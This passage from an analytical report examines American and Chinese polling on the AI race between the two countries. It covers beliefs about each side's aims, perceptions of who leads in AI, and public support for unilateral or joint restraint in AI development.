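### What Americans think China wants

There is much more evidence on what Americans think China is trying to achieve. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 78% said China wants to play a dominant role in the world, 11% said it wants to share leadership, and 8% said it wants no leading role. The Council, NPR and Ipsos polled 1,025 adults before President Trump's visit to Beijing. Republicans were the most likely to say China seeks dominance (89%), but 76% of Democrats and 75% of independents agreed.

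Chinese people see their country's role differently. In a 2025 survey, 41% of Chinese respondents said China should be the dominant world leader, while 48% preferred shared leadership. This doesn't prove the Americans wrong, because they were judging what China wants, which many would take to mean its government, while Chinese respondents were saying what they thought it should do.

Most Americans also see China as an opponent. In the Council's poll, 37% called it a rival and 21% an adversary, while 18% called it a necessary partner and 2% an ally. In the American Compass poll, which YouGov conducted among 1,000 registered voters between 1 and 5 May, 61% chose rival or adversary. American Compass campaigns for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, but its figure is close to the 58% found by the Council, which has no such campaign.

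Groups that are more hostile to China in general were also more likely to doubt that it would keep an AI agreement. Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to think China wants dominance, and in 2024 they were 16 points more likely to have no trust in its compliance. The pattern by age is stronger. American Compass found that the share calling China a rival or adversary exceeded the share calling it an ally or potential partner by 60 points among baby boomers and 22 points among Generation Z. Younger generations were also less distrustful of China on AI.

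So general views of China are probably a fair guide to who would expect it to cheat on an AI agreement, but they are a poor guide to how many people would expect this or how strongly. The pattern also fits the sceptical view that people asked about compliance simply report how they feel about China. To test this, a pollster would have to ask the same people about China's aims, their feelings towards it and how they expect it to respond to a slowdown, then check whether people with the same feelings expected different responses.

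Most Democrats (76%) think China wants to dominate, but only 10% call it an adversary, compared with 32% of Republicans. Americans are more worried about China's economic power (56%) than its military power (29%), so many may expect China to keep developing commercial AI even if it accepted limits on military uses.

Americans who agree that the Chinese Communist Party controls the country's companies could similarly make opposite predictions about an AI agreement. A government with that much control could hide forbidden work inside a private firm, but it could also order every Chinese lab to slow down, which might be harder in the United States.

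People who see China as an opponent can still want to make deals with it. American Compass labelled 39% of voters "China Hawks" because they saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip exports. Of these voters, 55% wanted Trump to seek a deal in Beijing that would increase economic cooperation, while 24% wanted a hard line. They may trust a trade deal more than an agreement to limit AI. If China stopped buying American soybeans, the United States would soon notice and could raise tariffs again, but a secret AI project might stay hidden until it had given China the lead.

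## Who is thought to be ahead, and who is trusted

Pollsters ask which country is ahead in AI far more often than they ask what either country would do if the other held back. Even beliefs about who is ahead are hard to measure, and two polls from the summer of 2026 got different results on which country Americans put first.

### The Pew survey of June 2026

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). The share who said China was more advanced in developing AI was three times the share who said the United States was, and a third were not sure.

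| Group | US more advanced (%) | About equal (%) | China more advanced (%) | Not sure (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 12 | 18 | 36 | 33 |
| Republicans and leaners | 17 | 20 | 30 | 33 |
| Democrats and leaners | 9 | 16 | 43 | 32 |
| Men | 18 | 22 | 31 | 29 |
| Women | 7 | 14 | 41 | 37 |
| Use AI chatbots | 16 | 20 | 36 | 28 |
| Do not use them | 9 | 16 | 36 | 38 |

China came first in every group. Chatbot users were less often unsure but no less likely to put China ahead, even though the best-known chatbots are American.

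Pew also asked how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not at all important. Republicans (54%) were more likely than Democrats (34%) to call it extremely or very important, and people aged 65 and over (56%) were more likely to do so than those under 30 (26%).

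### Fifteen countries, without China

The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that in 11 of them, more people saw China than the United States as the leader in AI. The exceptions were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States. *AI becomes a top global concern* (Zhang and Johnson) lists the other 11 countries as Canada, France, Germany, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa.

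The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes "a clear majority" for China in those 11 countries. Wilkins's *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI* gives national figures below a clear majority.

| Country | US ahead (%) | China ahead (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 51 | 24 |
| Mexico | 36 | 49 |
| United Kingdom | 26 | 44 |
| Canada | 27 | 40 |
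| France | 27 | 40 |

About a third of Canadian and French respondents picked neither country, so China led there without convincing most people.

Chen (2026) points out in *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* that Public First did not poll in China. Its results therefore cannot show whether Chinese people think their own country is ahead. Their opinion would matter more for a race than that of Canadians.

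Public First also measured trust in each country's AI models, subtracting the share who distrusted them from the share who trusted them. Japan came first at +22 and the United States second at +16, while China came tenth at −8. The Next Web reports that people trusted their own country's models most, and that China drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Outside the United States, 19% of people distrusted American models, but most of those people still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

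This is trust in a product. More than three-quarters of respondents wanted their data kept inside their own country, and someone could avoid a Chinese chatbot for that reason whether or not they trusted the Chinese government to keep a promise to slow down.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 survey in 25 countries, asked people whom they trusted to regulate AI, which is somewhat closer to the subject of restraint. More people trusted their own country and the European Union than trusted the United States or China. In Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria, people were more likely to trust China than the United States (The National, 2025). But a government can regulate AI strictly at home, for instance by censoring chatbots, and still develop it as fast as possible.

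China is now ahead of the United States in general favourability. Pew surveyed 36 countries and territories between February and May 2026, during which time the United States and Israel launched a war against Iran. People viewed China more favourably than the United States in 25 of them and less favourably in six, according to a news report archived by Stealth Edit Watch. But Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) shows that more people said the American government respects its people's freedoms than said the same of China's.

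People outside the United States and China do not simply trust one country and distrust the other. Their governments will not decide whether the two countries race, but they would have a say in the kind of United Nations framework that Chinese officials have called for. China might find more support there than its score for AI models suggests.

### Why two polls of Americans disagree

In Public First's survey, Americans put their own country ahead by 51% to 24%, but in Pew's they put China ahead by 36% to 12%. Sampling error is far too small to explain the difference. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points, and Public First questioned about 1,200 people per country on average, which would normally mean a margin of around 3 points.

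Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) let respondents say the two countries were "about equally advanced". Public First apparently did not offer this option, since its figures among Americans for the United States (51%), China (24%) and "don't know" (25%) add up to 100%.

The lack of an "equal" option in Public First's survey does not fully explain the difference. If everyone who told Pew that the countries were equal had chosen the United States instead, the American share would have risen from 12% to 30%, still below China's 36%. Public First's undecided share was also eight points lower, but adding those points to the American side brings it only to 38%. The difference in China's share is even harder to explain. Removing an option should push people towards the remaining ones, yet Public First's figure for China was 12 points lower than Pew's.

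The samples may also have differed. Pew interviewed its panel online and by phone. Public First may have used an anonymous online survey weighted to match the population, as it did for another AI poll described in *New Polling for Google UK* (Walkden, 2026). An online sample could contain too many people who know AI well and use American products. But on Pew's figures, even a sample made up entirely of chatbot users would put China ahead by 20 points, and one made up entirely of men would do so by 13.

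The surveys also worded their questions differently. Pew asked which country was "more advanced" in developing AI. News reports describe Public First's question as about capability and innovation, and Dahlkamp writes of Americans seeing their country as the "dominant" AI power. A respondent could think that American companies dominate the business while Chinese engineers do the more advanced work, and so answer these questions differently. But the phrases are close in meaning, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain a difference this large. Earlier questions in the surveys may also have affected the answers.

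*What Americans Think About American Power Today* (Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson, 2026) gives Pew's result some support. In its YouGov poll of 1,500 adults in late 2025, 63% said China had a technological advantage over the United States, including majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (62%) and Republicans (52%). That poll was also online, which is another reason to doubt that online samples favour the United States. But the question was about technology in general, and respondents may have been thinking of electric cars or factories.

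Pew's survey is probably the better guide, since it let people answer "equal" and its exact question is public. It is safer to conclude that many Americans have no settled view of who is ahead and give whichever answer the question brings to mind.

### How large the real gap is

The United States is far ahead in computing power, although China is adding capacity quickly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on 6 November, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of 81,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. The site had the capacity of 19,000 in March, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 in early 2028.

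But Huawei's chip production is much smaller than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 11% of Nvidia's even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. That implies about 1% without smuggling. American exports could narrow the gap faster than Chinese production. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

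The two countries are much closer in models than in chips. Stanford University's annual AI Index found that the American lead had almost disappeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *China has erased the US lead in AI* (April 2026). On that evidence, "about equally advanced" was a reasonable answer to Pew's question, but "China is more advanced" is harder to defend for either models or chips. In January, Chinese technology leaders were playing down the chances of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

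President Trump's view of which country leads in AI is closer to these measures than the public's view is. On the day Pew published its results, he said, "We're leading China. We want to keep it that way," according to Seth and Quaggin in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*. An American who supports racing because they think China is ahead therefore agrees with Trump on policy but disagrees with him about which country leads.

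### From standing to conduct

An American who believes that China is eight months ahead could reasonably expect it to press on, because it is close to winning and stopping would give the United States time to catch up. She could also reasonably expect China to be more willing to slow down, because it could pause for six months while the United States kept going and still be two months ahead.

Being behind can also make a country either more or less willing to race. A country that trails by a few months may race harder because it thinks it can catch up, and may refuse a freeze that would keep it behind permanently. If it trails by two years, it may prefer a deal because it cannot win and fears what the leader will build. Chris McGuire's argument for export controls relies on this difference, since he claims China would want limits only once it was 18 to 24 months behind. Pew asked only which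 country was ahead, although the size of the gap can matter more.

Which country a person thinks is ahead also affects whether they would want their own country to pause. A six-month pause by the United States alone would reduce an eight-month lead to two months, or increase an eight-month deficit to 14 months. Someone who thinks China is ahead would therefore usually need to trust China more before supporting a pause, unless they also thought the United States was unlikely to win by racing.

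In Pew's results, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put China ahead, and women more likely than men. Democrats and women were also less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (36% of women did, against 50% of men). These results do not suggest that seeing China ahead makes people keen to race. They are weak evidence, though, because party and sex are linked to many other opinions, and people can want the United States to lead without accepting less safety to achieve it. Pew could check by comparing people within each party who disagree about which country is ahead.

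America's New Majority Project tested this more directly in its 2024 poll, asking voters for their view on AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits. There was no comparison group, so some of the rise may come from asking people twice. Even if the prospect of Chinese leadership caused the whole rise, it changed the preferences of only a minority, and the question did not cover what those voters expected China to do.

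Worry about falling behind is also a poor guide to who people think is ahead. In the Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026), 75% of Americans were concerned about China developing more advanced AI than the United States, compared with 78% a year earlier. They may think China is already ahead, or they may want to keep it from getting ahead. AI also didn't stand out as a concern, since between 71% and 82% were concerned about each of the 11 Chinese activities listed, from spying to buying American land.

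Knowing who someone thinks is ahead therefore tells us very little about whether they expect China to race. It tells us more about how harmful they think it would be to hold back alone, but only if we also know what they think losing the lead would mean. In the YouGov poll that Chivvis and colleagues designed, 62% of Americans did not expect to be worse off themselves if China became the stronger power, and only 14% expected to be much worse off. The question was not about AI, and a person might fear a Chinese superintelligence far more than a powerful China. But if Americans feel the same way about AI, many could think China is ahead, doubt that it will slow down, and still not see an American pause as a disaster.

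## Whether Americans would accept restraint if China did not

Expectations about China can keep Americans in a race only if Americans would race if China raced and hold back if China held back, as in an assurance game. But some Americans may want restraint even if China races, and others may want to win even if China holds back.

Two questions would be enough to tell these people apart.

| | Should the US slow down if China does too? | Should the US slow down if China does not? |
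| --- | --- | --- |
| Unconditional restraint | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional restraint | Yes | No |
| Unconditional racing | No | No |

A few people might oppose American restraint if China stopped, because they would take the easy victory, but support it if China continued, because they would rather let China go ahead alone than have both countries cutting corners at once.

No pollster discussed below asked both questions. Most asked something like the second, but they described the drawbacks of slowing down in very different ways. Someone who still supports restraint after hearing that China may take the lead probably supports it unconditionally. Someone who rejects restraint at that point could belong to either of the other groups.

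### How support changes when pollsters state the cost

Several of the organisations behind these polls had an interest in the answers. The AI Policy Institute, which polled voters in 2024 and 2026, advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, according to TIME. Gallup ran the 2025 survey described in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works to strengthen American competitiveness in AI. America's New Majority Project was interested in how the threat of China could weaken support for limits. Public First, which ran the survey in *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), has also polled for Google. In the foreword to that report, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation argues that the United States must stay on the frontier of AI.

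The other pollsters had no obvious stake in the result. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 adults, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a national poll of adults. Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) and Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025) each report a news organisation's survey of about 1,000 registered voters. The question about foreign competitors comes from AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters.

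The table runs from questions that mention no cost to a question in which China takes the lead.

| Cost of restraint in the question | Poll | For restraint (%) | Against (%) | Unsure (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Verasight, July–August 2025 | 67 | 16 | 17 |
| None | America's New Majority Project, May 2024, first answer | 66 | 19 | 15 |
| AI develops more slowly | Gallup, in Vigers and Lall, 2025 | 80 | 9 | 11 |
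| AI develops more slowly | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| Less focus on staying ahead of foreign competitors | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 69 | 19 | 12 |
| Less effort to stay ahead of countries like China | Fox News, in Balara, December 2025 | About 80 | About 20 | – |
| Countries like China might become the world leader | Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | 43 | 33 | 23 |
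| China might become the world leader | America's New Majority Project, May 2024, second answer | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| The US slows down and lets countries like China take the lead | Public First, in Dupont and colleagues, 2024 | 35 | 43 | 22 |

In the table, support for restraint is higher in the two polls that mention slower development than in the two that mention no downside, probably because the polls asked about different policies. Verasight asked about pausing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, while Gallup and Quinnipiac asked about safety rules, which a person can support while expecting them to slow development only a little. Gallup's respondents also had to choose between maintaining rules and reducing them, so choosing faster development meant giving up protections they may have thought they already had.

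The AI Policy Institute's interest in the result does not seem to explain the high figures, since its 69% is lower than the 80% found by Gallup, whose partner wants the United States to compete harder. But some of the institute's wording favored its own side. In June 2024 it found that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. It described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which is hard to oppose.

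Support drops sharply when restraint would mean letting China take the lead. The Fox News poll presented China as a reason to go fast, but voters could choose caution and still assume that the United States would stay ahead. That assumption is harder to make in the last three rows of the table, where support for restraint is between 35% and 50%.

Two other polls fall in or just above that range. Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter regulation even if it might mean ceding the lead to China. More Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it. Respondents to the Politico Poll of September 2026 split on whether to risk falling behind, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, as Goddard reports. Many people who fear a catastrophe are therefore unwilling to risk falling behind,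 or do not think an American slowdown would prevent one.

Change Research and Public First asked Americans about similar trade-offs and got different results. Voters who chose restraint in the Change Research poll had to accept only that the US might lose its lead, while people who chose it in the Public First survey had to accept "letting" China have the lead, which makes restraint sound like surrender. Americans also heard many more warnings about AI between 2024 and 2026, some from the heads of AI companies, and may have become more willing to risk the lead for safety. The two polls differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

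### The one question that pollsters asked twice

America's New Majority Project (2024) provides the best evidence on the effect of mentioning China, because it asked the same voters the same question before and after raising the threat of China leading in AI. The question was whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that limited its development. After the threat was raised, support for limits fell by 16 points, or about a quarter of those who had first chosen limits.

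The change could have happened in two ways. Some voters may have decided that a Chinese lead would be worse than they had thought, which makes it less worthwhile for the United States to hold back alone. Others may have been reminded that China would probably keep going. Evidence of Chinese restraint would directly address the second worry. It might also ease the first, since China is less likely to take the lead if it slows down too.

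Considerations other than China also reduce support for a pause. The Politico Poll of over 2,000 adults also included a choice between pausing AI development and continuing because of its potential benefits. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 48% favoured a pause, well below Verasight's 67%. Trump voters were closely divided, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing, while Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%. Some of the fall in the table may therefore come from hearing any good argument for speed, whether or not it mentions China.

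The alternative offered can matter even more. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than existing systems. Voters chose the ban over no regulation by 63% to 17%, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety measures, which 66% preferred. Support for the ban was 42 points lower in the second case, and neither question mentioned China. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) notes that the first result looks more like a rejection of unregulated AI than a demand for a ban.

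Quoting the 63% as support for stopping AI unilaterally therefore overstates that support. The 21% may understate support for restraint, because many people who preferred safety measures to a ban might still want to slow AI down.

### Wanting to lead without wanting to race

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 people that RAND, a policy research organisation, carried out that spring and funded from its own income and philanthropic gifts. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of the United States being the world leader in AI at 6 or higher, including 37% who rated it 10. The same share rated their concern about China becoming the leader at 6 or higher. RAND concluded that the public agrees AI is a contest the country must win, and it treats the public's desire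 to lead as support for the government's competitive approach.

The survey doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because respondents could rate leadership a 10 without giving up anything for it. Someone who did so may rate human control of AI just as highly. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% would keep safety rules even if development slowed. The two shares add up to 159%, so at least 59% of adults must hold both views. The same calculation shows that at least 65% both agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way and wanted to keep the rules.

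A belief that the American lead was secure probably doesn't explain why most of these people chose safety. Only 12% of Gallup's respondents thought the United States was moving ahead of other countries, while 22% thought it was falling behind. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that 15% of Americans were confident that their country would have the most advanced AI in a decade.

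RAND also found that people who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important, after allowing for age, sex and education, but were no more worried about China leading. RAND inferred that many Americans want to lead mainly for the benefits of AI. Reassurance about China would not weaken that wish. But people can want those benefits without being willing to accept less safety to get them first, and only those who would accept less safety favour racing.

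Polls taken after the slowdown debate began in September 2026 suggest that most people want something milder than a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% said American AI companies should slow down, and 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In total, 77% wanted American firms to hold back in some way, but the question covered only those firms, so respondents had to guess what Chinese firms would be doing.

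The AP-NORC poll, run by The Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

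Those ratings are a useful guide to people's priorities, but not to what they would give up. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still oppose an American slowdown because she believes the United States has no choice while China keeps going. The 64% would include her.

### How large the three groups might be

The reasons people gave Public First show that the same answer can reflect different preferences. A Republican man who wanted the United States to stay at the frontier said that other countries "will have no limits" and would overtake the United States if it adopted any. He might change his mind if he believed China would accept limits too. Another Republican who chose the same answer simply didn't want China "ahead in anything", so a promise of Chinese restraint would probably not satisfy him.

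A third Republican man saw China as a threat but still chose responsible development, because he thought the United States could deal with China better than with AI running out of control. In the game's terms, he prefers holding back alone to both countries racing. Many others who made the same choice did not mention China. They talked about ethics, quality or robots taking over, so they may have preferred restraint without deciding whether they would accept a Chinese lead.

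The AI Policy Institute's June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans came closest to measuring whether they would support racing regardless of what China did. Of the respondents, 50% said the United States should use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing requirements. Only 23% said it should build such AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. This choice between restraint by everyone and an American victory is nearly the comparison that distinguishes an assurance game from a prisoner's dilemma.

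But the option described restraint that the United States would impose from a position of strength. Someone who likes that idea might reject an equal agreement in which American labs also had to admit inspectors. Others may have chosen to race because they doubted that the United States could stop China, and would have accepted joint restraint if they thought it would work. The 23% could therefore overstate or understate support for joint restraint.

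Combining this poll with the two other polls from 2024 gives a rough estimate of the size of all three groups. Between 35% (Public First) and 50% (America's New Majority Project) chose restraint even if China might take the lead as a result, and these people are the most likely to support restraint whatever China does. Between 33% and 43% chose speed. If 23% of Americans would race even when China held back, the rest of those who chose speed, 10% to 20% of Americans, would hold back only if China did.

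| Group | Rough share of Americans (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Unconditional restraint | 35–50 |
| Conditional restraint | 10–20 |
| Unconditional racing | 23 |
| Unsure | 17–22 |

These figures could easily be wrong by ten points or more, because they come from different samples and different questions. The split among people who chose speed is the least reliable. If only 9% would race unconditionally, matching the share that chose speed over safety rules in the Gallup survey, the conditional group would grow to between 24% and 34%. The first group probably includes some people who did not believe that China would take the lead, or who thought it already had and so saw little threat in losing the lead.

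Even so, the estimates make it unlikely that most Americans support racing only because they expect China to race. More seem willing to hold back whatever China does. Those whose view depends on China could still be decisive, since neither of the other groups is clearly a majority. In 2024, few voters trusted China to comply with an AI agreement, so many in this group would probably oppose restraint until they saw a way to check what China was doing.

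### The missing option of joint restraint

Most of these questions have no good answer for someone who would slow down only if China did. In the trade-offs described here, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Fox News, Napolitan News Service, Change Research, Public First and America's New Majority Project did not include restraint by both countries as an option, and neither did Politico in its question about falling behind. Such a respondent had to choose between slowing down alone and racing, or say they were unsure. Verasight's question about a pause did not mention other countries. RAND and AP-NORC asked how important it was to lead or compete, without offering a choice between racing and restraint, so their results cannot be used to identify these respondents either.

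In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked voters about a proposal from some policymakers that the United States work with other countries on shared safety standards, as countries do for nuclear technology and aviation. The question included the objection that this could slow American progress while adversaries like China kept developing AI without restrictions. Voters supported the proposal by 55% to 26%. Republicans supported it by 49% to 33%, Democrats by 55% to 28% and independents by 60% to 16%.

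The argument for the standards was about coordinating with allies, and the argument against them was based on China being outside them, so this was still not restraint by both countries. If anything, the 55% would accept some limits even though China might refuse them, provided that friendly countries accepted them too. Gallup found a similar preference for working with allies. In its survey, 42% wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of close allies, and 14% independently.

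Adding joint restraint as an option could change the results a great deal. When the AI Policy Institute asked about data centres, 57% of voters wanted to keep new ones out of their community if the alternative was allowing them with no AI-specific regulation. That fell to 38% when the alternative was allowing them with safety rules for the AI. A question about China that offered a third option, in which both countries slow down under inspection, might similarly draw people away from racing. The option would probably also attract many who now choose to slow down alone, so pollsters would need to ask those people what they would want if China refused.

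## What Chinese respondents expect of the United States

No known survey asks people in China whether the United States would restrain its AI if China did, or whether it would keep an AI agreement. Chinese researchers may have asked such questions in studies little read outside China. The closest question in English-language research is how far respondents trust the United States to behave responsibly in the world. It comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), for which Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, about military AI. The question is so broad that a Chinese respondent could easily answer it with Taiwan or tariffs in mind.

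Pollsters know more about what people in China think the United States wants, and about how they want their own government to respond.

### The belief that America wants to contain China

The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing surveys Chinese opinion on security every year. Its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) uses 2,000 valid responses collected online in July and September 2025. Of the respondents, 78.84% agreed that the United States is trying to contain China's development and rise. By comparison, 12.95% agreed that the United States hopes for healthy competition, and 14.88% that it hopes to cooperate with China for common prosperity.

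These shares add up to 106.67%, so some people must have chosen more than one statement. The question in the Chinese version of the report translates as "which do you agree with?", which allows several answers. The share who saw at least one friendly aim could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 28%. A respondent could consistently choose both containment and cooperation, since the United States could try to hold back Chinese chipmaking while hoping to sell China more soybeans.

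It is harder to tell whose answers the 78.84% covers. CISS divided respondents into four groups before asking about the United States. Three read positive, negative or neutral news about US-China trade, and a control group read nothing. The report does not break down the answers about American strategy by group or give the number of people who answered. The figure can't be a simple share of the whole sample of 2,000, because that would be 1,576.8 people.

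This matters because the tone of the news affected how people rated the United States. But if the figure combines four groups of equal size, fewer than half of the control group could have chosen containment only if more than 88% of the other three groups did, on average. Two of those three had read positive or neutral news, so most people who read nothing probably saw American strategy as containment too.

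The result is similar to one from March 2026, when 78% of Americans said that China wants to play a dominant role in the world. Neither question was about AI. Someone who believes the United States wants to contain China could expect the United States to develop AI as fast as it can, because a bigger lead would keep China down, or to propose that both countries slow down while it is ahead, because a freeze would preserve its lead. A person who expects a freeze proposal may think American restraint is quite likely and still see it as a trap. Evidence that American labs would slow down wouldn't reassure that person, who would want to know what China had to give up.

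CISS also asked how threatening 17 security problems were to China, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The table shows six of them.

| Threat to China | Average score | High or very high (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US–China strategic competition | 3.60 | 60 |
| International financial or economic crisis | 3.30 | 46 |
| Technology blockade and decoupling against China | 3.28 | 44 |
| Use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 34 |
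| Uncontrolled general or super AI | 2.86 | 30 |
| Nuclear war | 2.66 | 25 |

Competition with the United States ranked first among respondents' concerns, and uncontrolled AI ranked thirteenth. Respondents also worried more about other countries cutting off China's access to technology than about AI escaping human control. People with those priorities have less to gain from joint restraint, especially if it includes limits on chips. Some respondents may have scored uncontrolled AI low because they thought it was far off. The survey also took place a year before the warnings of September 2026.

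Despite expectations of US containment, more respondents were optimistic than pessimistic about relations with the United States over the next five years (47% to 23%).

### A threat with shared interests

China Pulse, a survey run by the US-based Carter Center and Emory University, found similar suspicion. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026) report in *Threat and Opportunity* that 73% of 2,506 Chinese adults agreed that the United States threatens China's national security, while 14% disagreed. In a smaller trial survey in the summer of 2025, 61% agreed. Among people who saw a threat, 83% thought American policy on Taiwan was part of it, 80% mentioned economics and trade, and only 31% were concerned about American political values.

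71% of respondents said the United States and China had common interests in global security, and 68% said the same about technological innovation. But governments often fail to cooperate even when they have common interests. Someone could believe that Americans would benefit from safer AI and still expect the US government to race.

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center commissioned a phone survey of 1,002 adults in China between April and June 2025. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* that 83% said the United States was not a friend to China. Yet only 15% wanted China to concentrate on limiting American power. Another 23% preferred friendly cooperation, and 61% wanted China to cooperate "when appropriate" and limit American power "when appropriate". Almost anyone could agree with that last option, because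 it leaves each respondent to decide what is appropriate. Someone who wanted to reward American restraint could choose it, and so could someone who wanted to cooperate only while China was catching up.

Respondents who thought the United States had the stronger economy were more likely than average to favour friendly cooperation (32%), and those who thought China did were more likely than average to favour limiting American power (25%). This only loosely fits Treasury Secretary Bessent's claim that China is willing to talk because the United States is ahead, since he was describing the Chinese government and the survey was about economic strength.

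Two of the surveys also asked how China should react to hostile American moves. In the CISS survey, 85% supported countermeasures if the United States raised tariffs. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (2026) reports that China Pulse respondents also favoured a hard line in any new trade war. They were less united about visas. Forty percent wanted China to match American restrictions on Chinese students and workers, 32% preferred to keep the current policy, and 28% wanted to encourage more Americans to come.

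In an assurance game, a country does best by matching its rival, and many Chinese respondents want to match hostile acts. Neither survey included a question about whether China should match restraint. Someone who wants China to retaliate against tariffs might also want it to match an American pause in AI development, or might see the pause as a chance to get ahead.

There is some evidence that Chinese people would accept limits on their own country. NORC's *2025 Chicago Council Survey* (2025) reports that 77% of phone survey respondents agreed that China should be more willing to make decisions within the United Nations, even if it sometimes had to accept a policy that was not its first choice. The public might therefore support AI rules under the United Nations, which Chinese officials have called for. But some respondents may assume that China's veto in the Security Council would keep any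 concessions small.

Nick Zeller of the Carter Center told an audience in March 2026 that the Chinese public believed it lived in a "G2 world", one led by two powers, and expected the United States "to meet them there", The Star reports. "Expect" here sounds more like a demand than a forecast. People who think their country has earned equal status may want Washington to treat it as an equal while doubting that it will. They would also have reason to reject an AI agreement designed to keep the United States ahead.

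### What students at two leading universities said

*How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, many of whose graduates go on to influential careers. When asked whether "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", 60.7% of the students disagreed and 25.68% agreed.

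Thinking that cooperation is necessary is different from expecting it. A student who saw a 90% chance of cooperation and one who saw a 10% chance could both disagree with the statement that AI would be safe without it, though the second would be far more pessimistic about the United States, China, or both. A student could also disagree because they thought AI would be dangerous whatever the two governments did.

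Corvino and Li's question about a pause is more useful because it offered joint restraint, an option most American polls leave out. They asked students whether they would support pausing the development of large AI systems "for at least six months worldwide". 35.16% were in favour, 43.29% were against, and 21% were neutral or uncertain.

Some students who opposed the pause may have doubted that American labs would stop. But the question described a worldwide pause, so students who took it at face value had no reason to fear that China would pause alone. Their optimism about AI is a more likely explanation for their opposition. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and only 17% were worried that it could threaten the human race. Many of them probably saw little advantage in a joint pause over continued development, so nothing they learned about American intentions would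 have made a pause attractive.

Corvino and Li compare their results with two American polls from 2023, in which 51% to 61% of respondents supported a pause. They also cite a survey by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, led by Yi Zeng, who signed the 2023 call for a pause. In that survey, 27.4% of Chinese respondents supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Another 5.65% supported a six-month pause on all research into large models.

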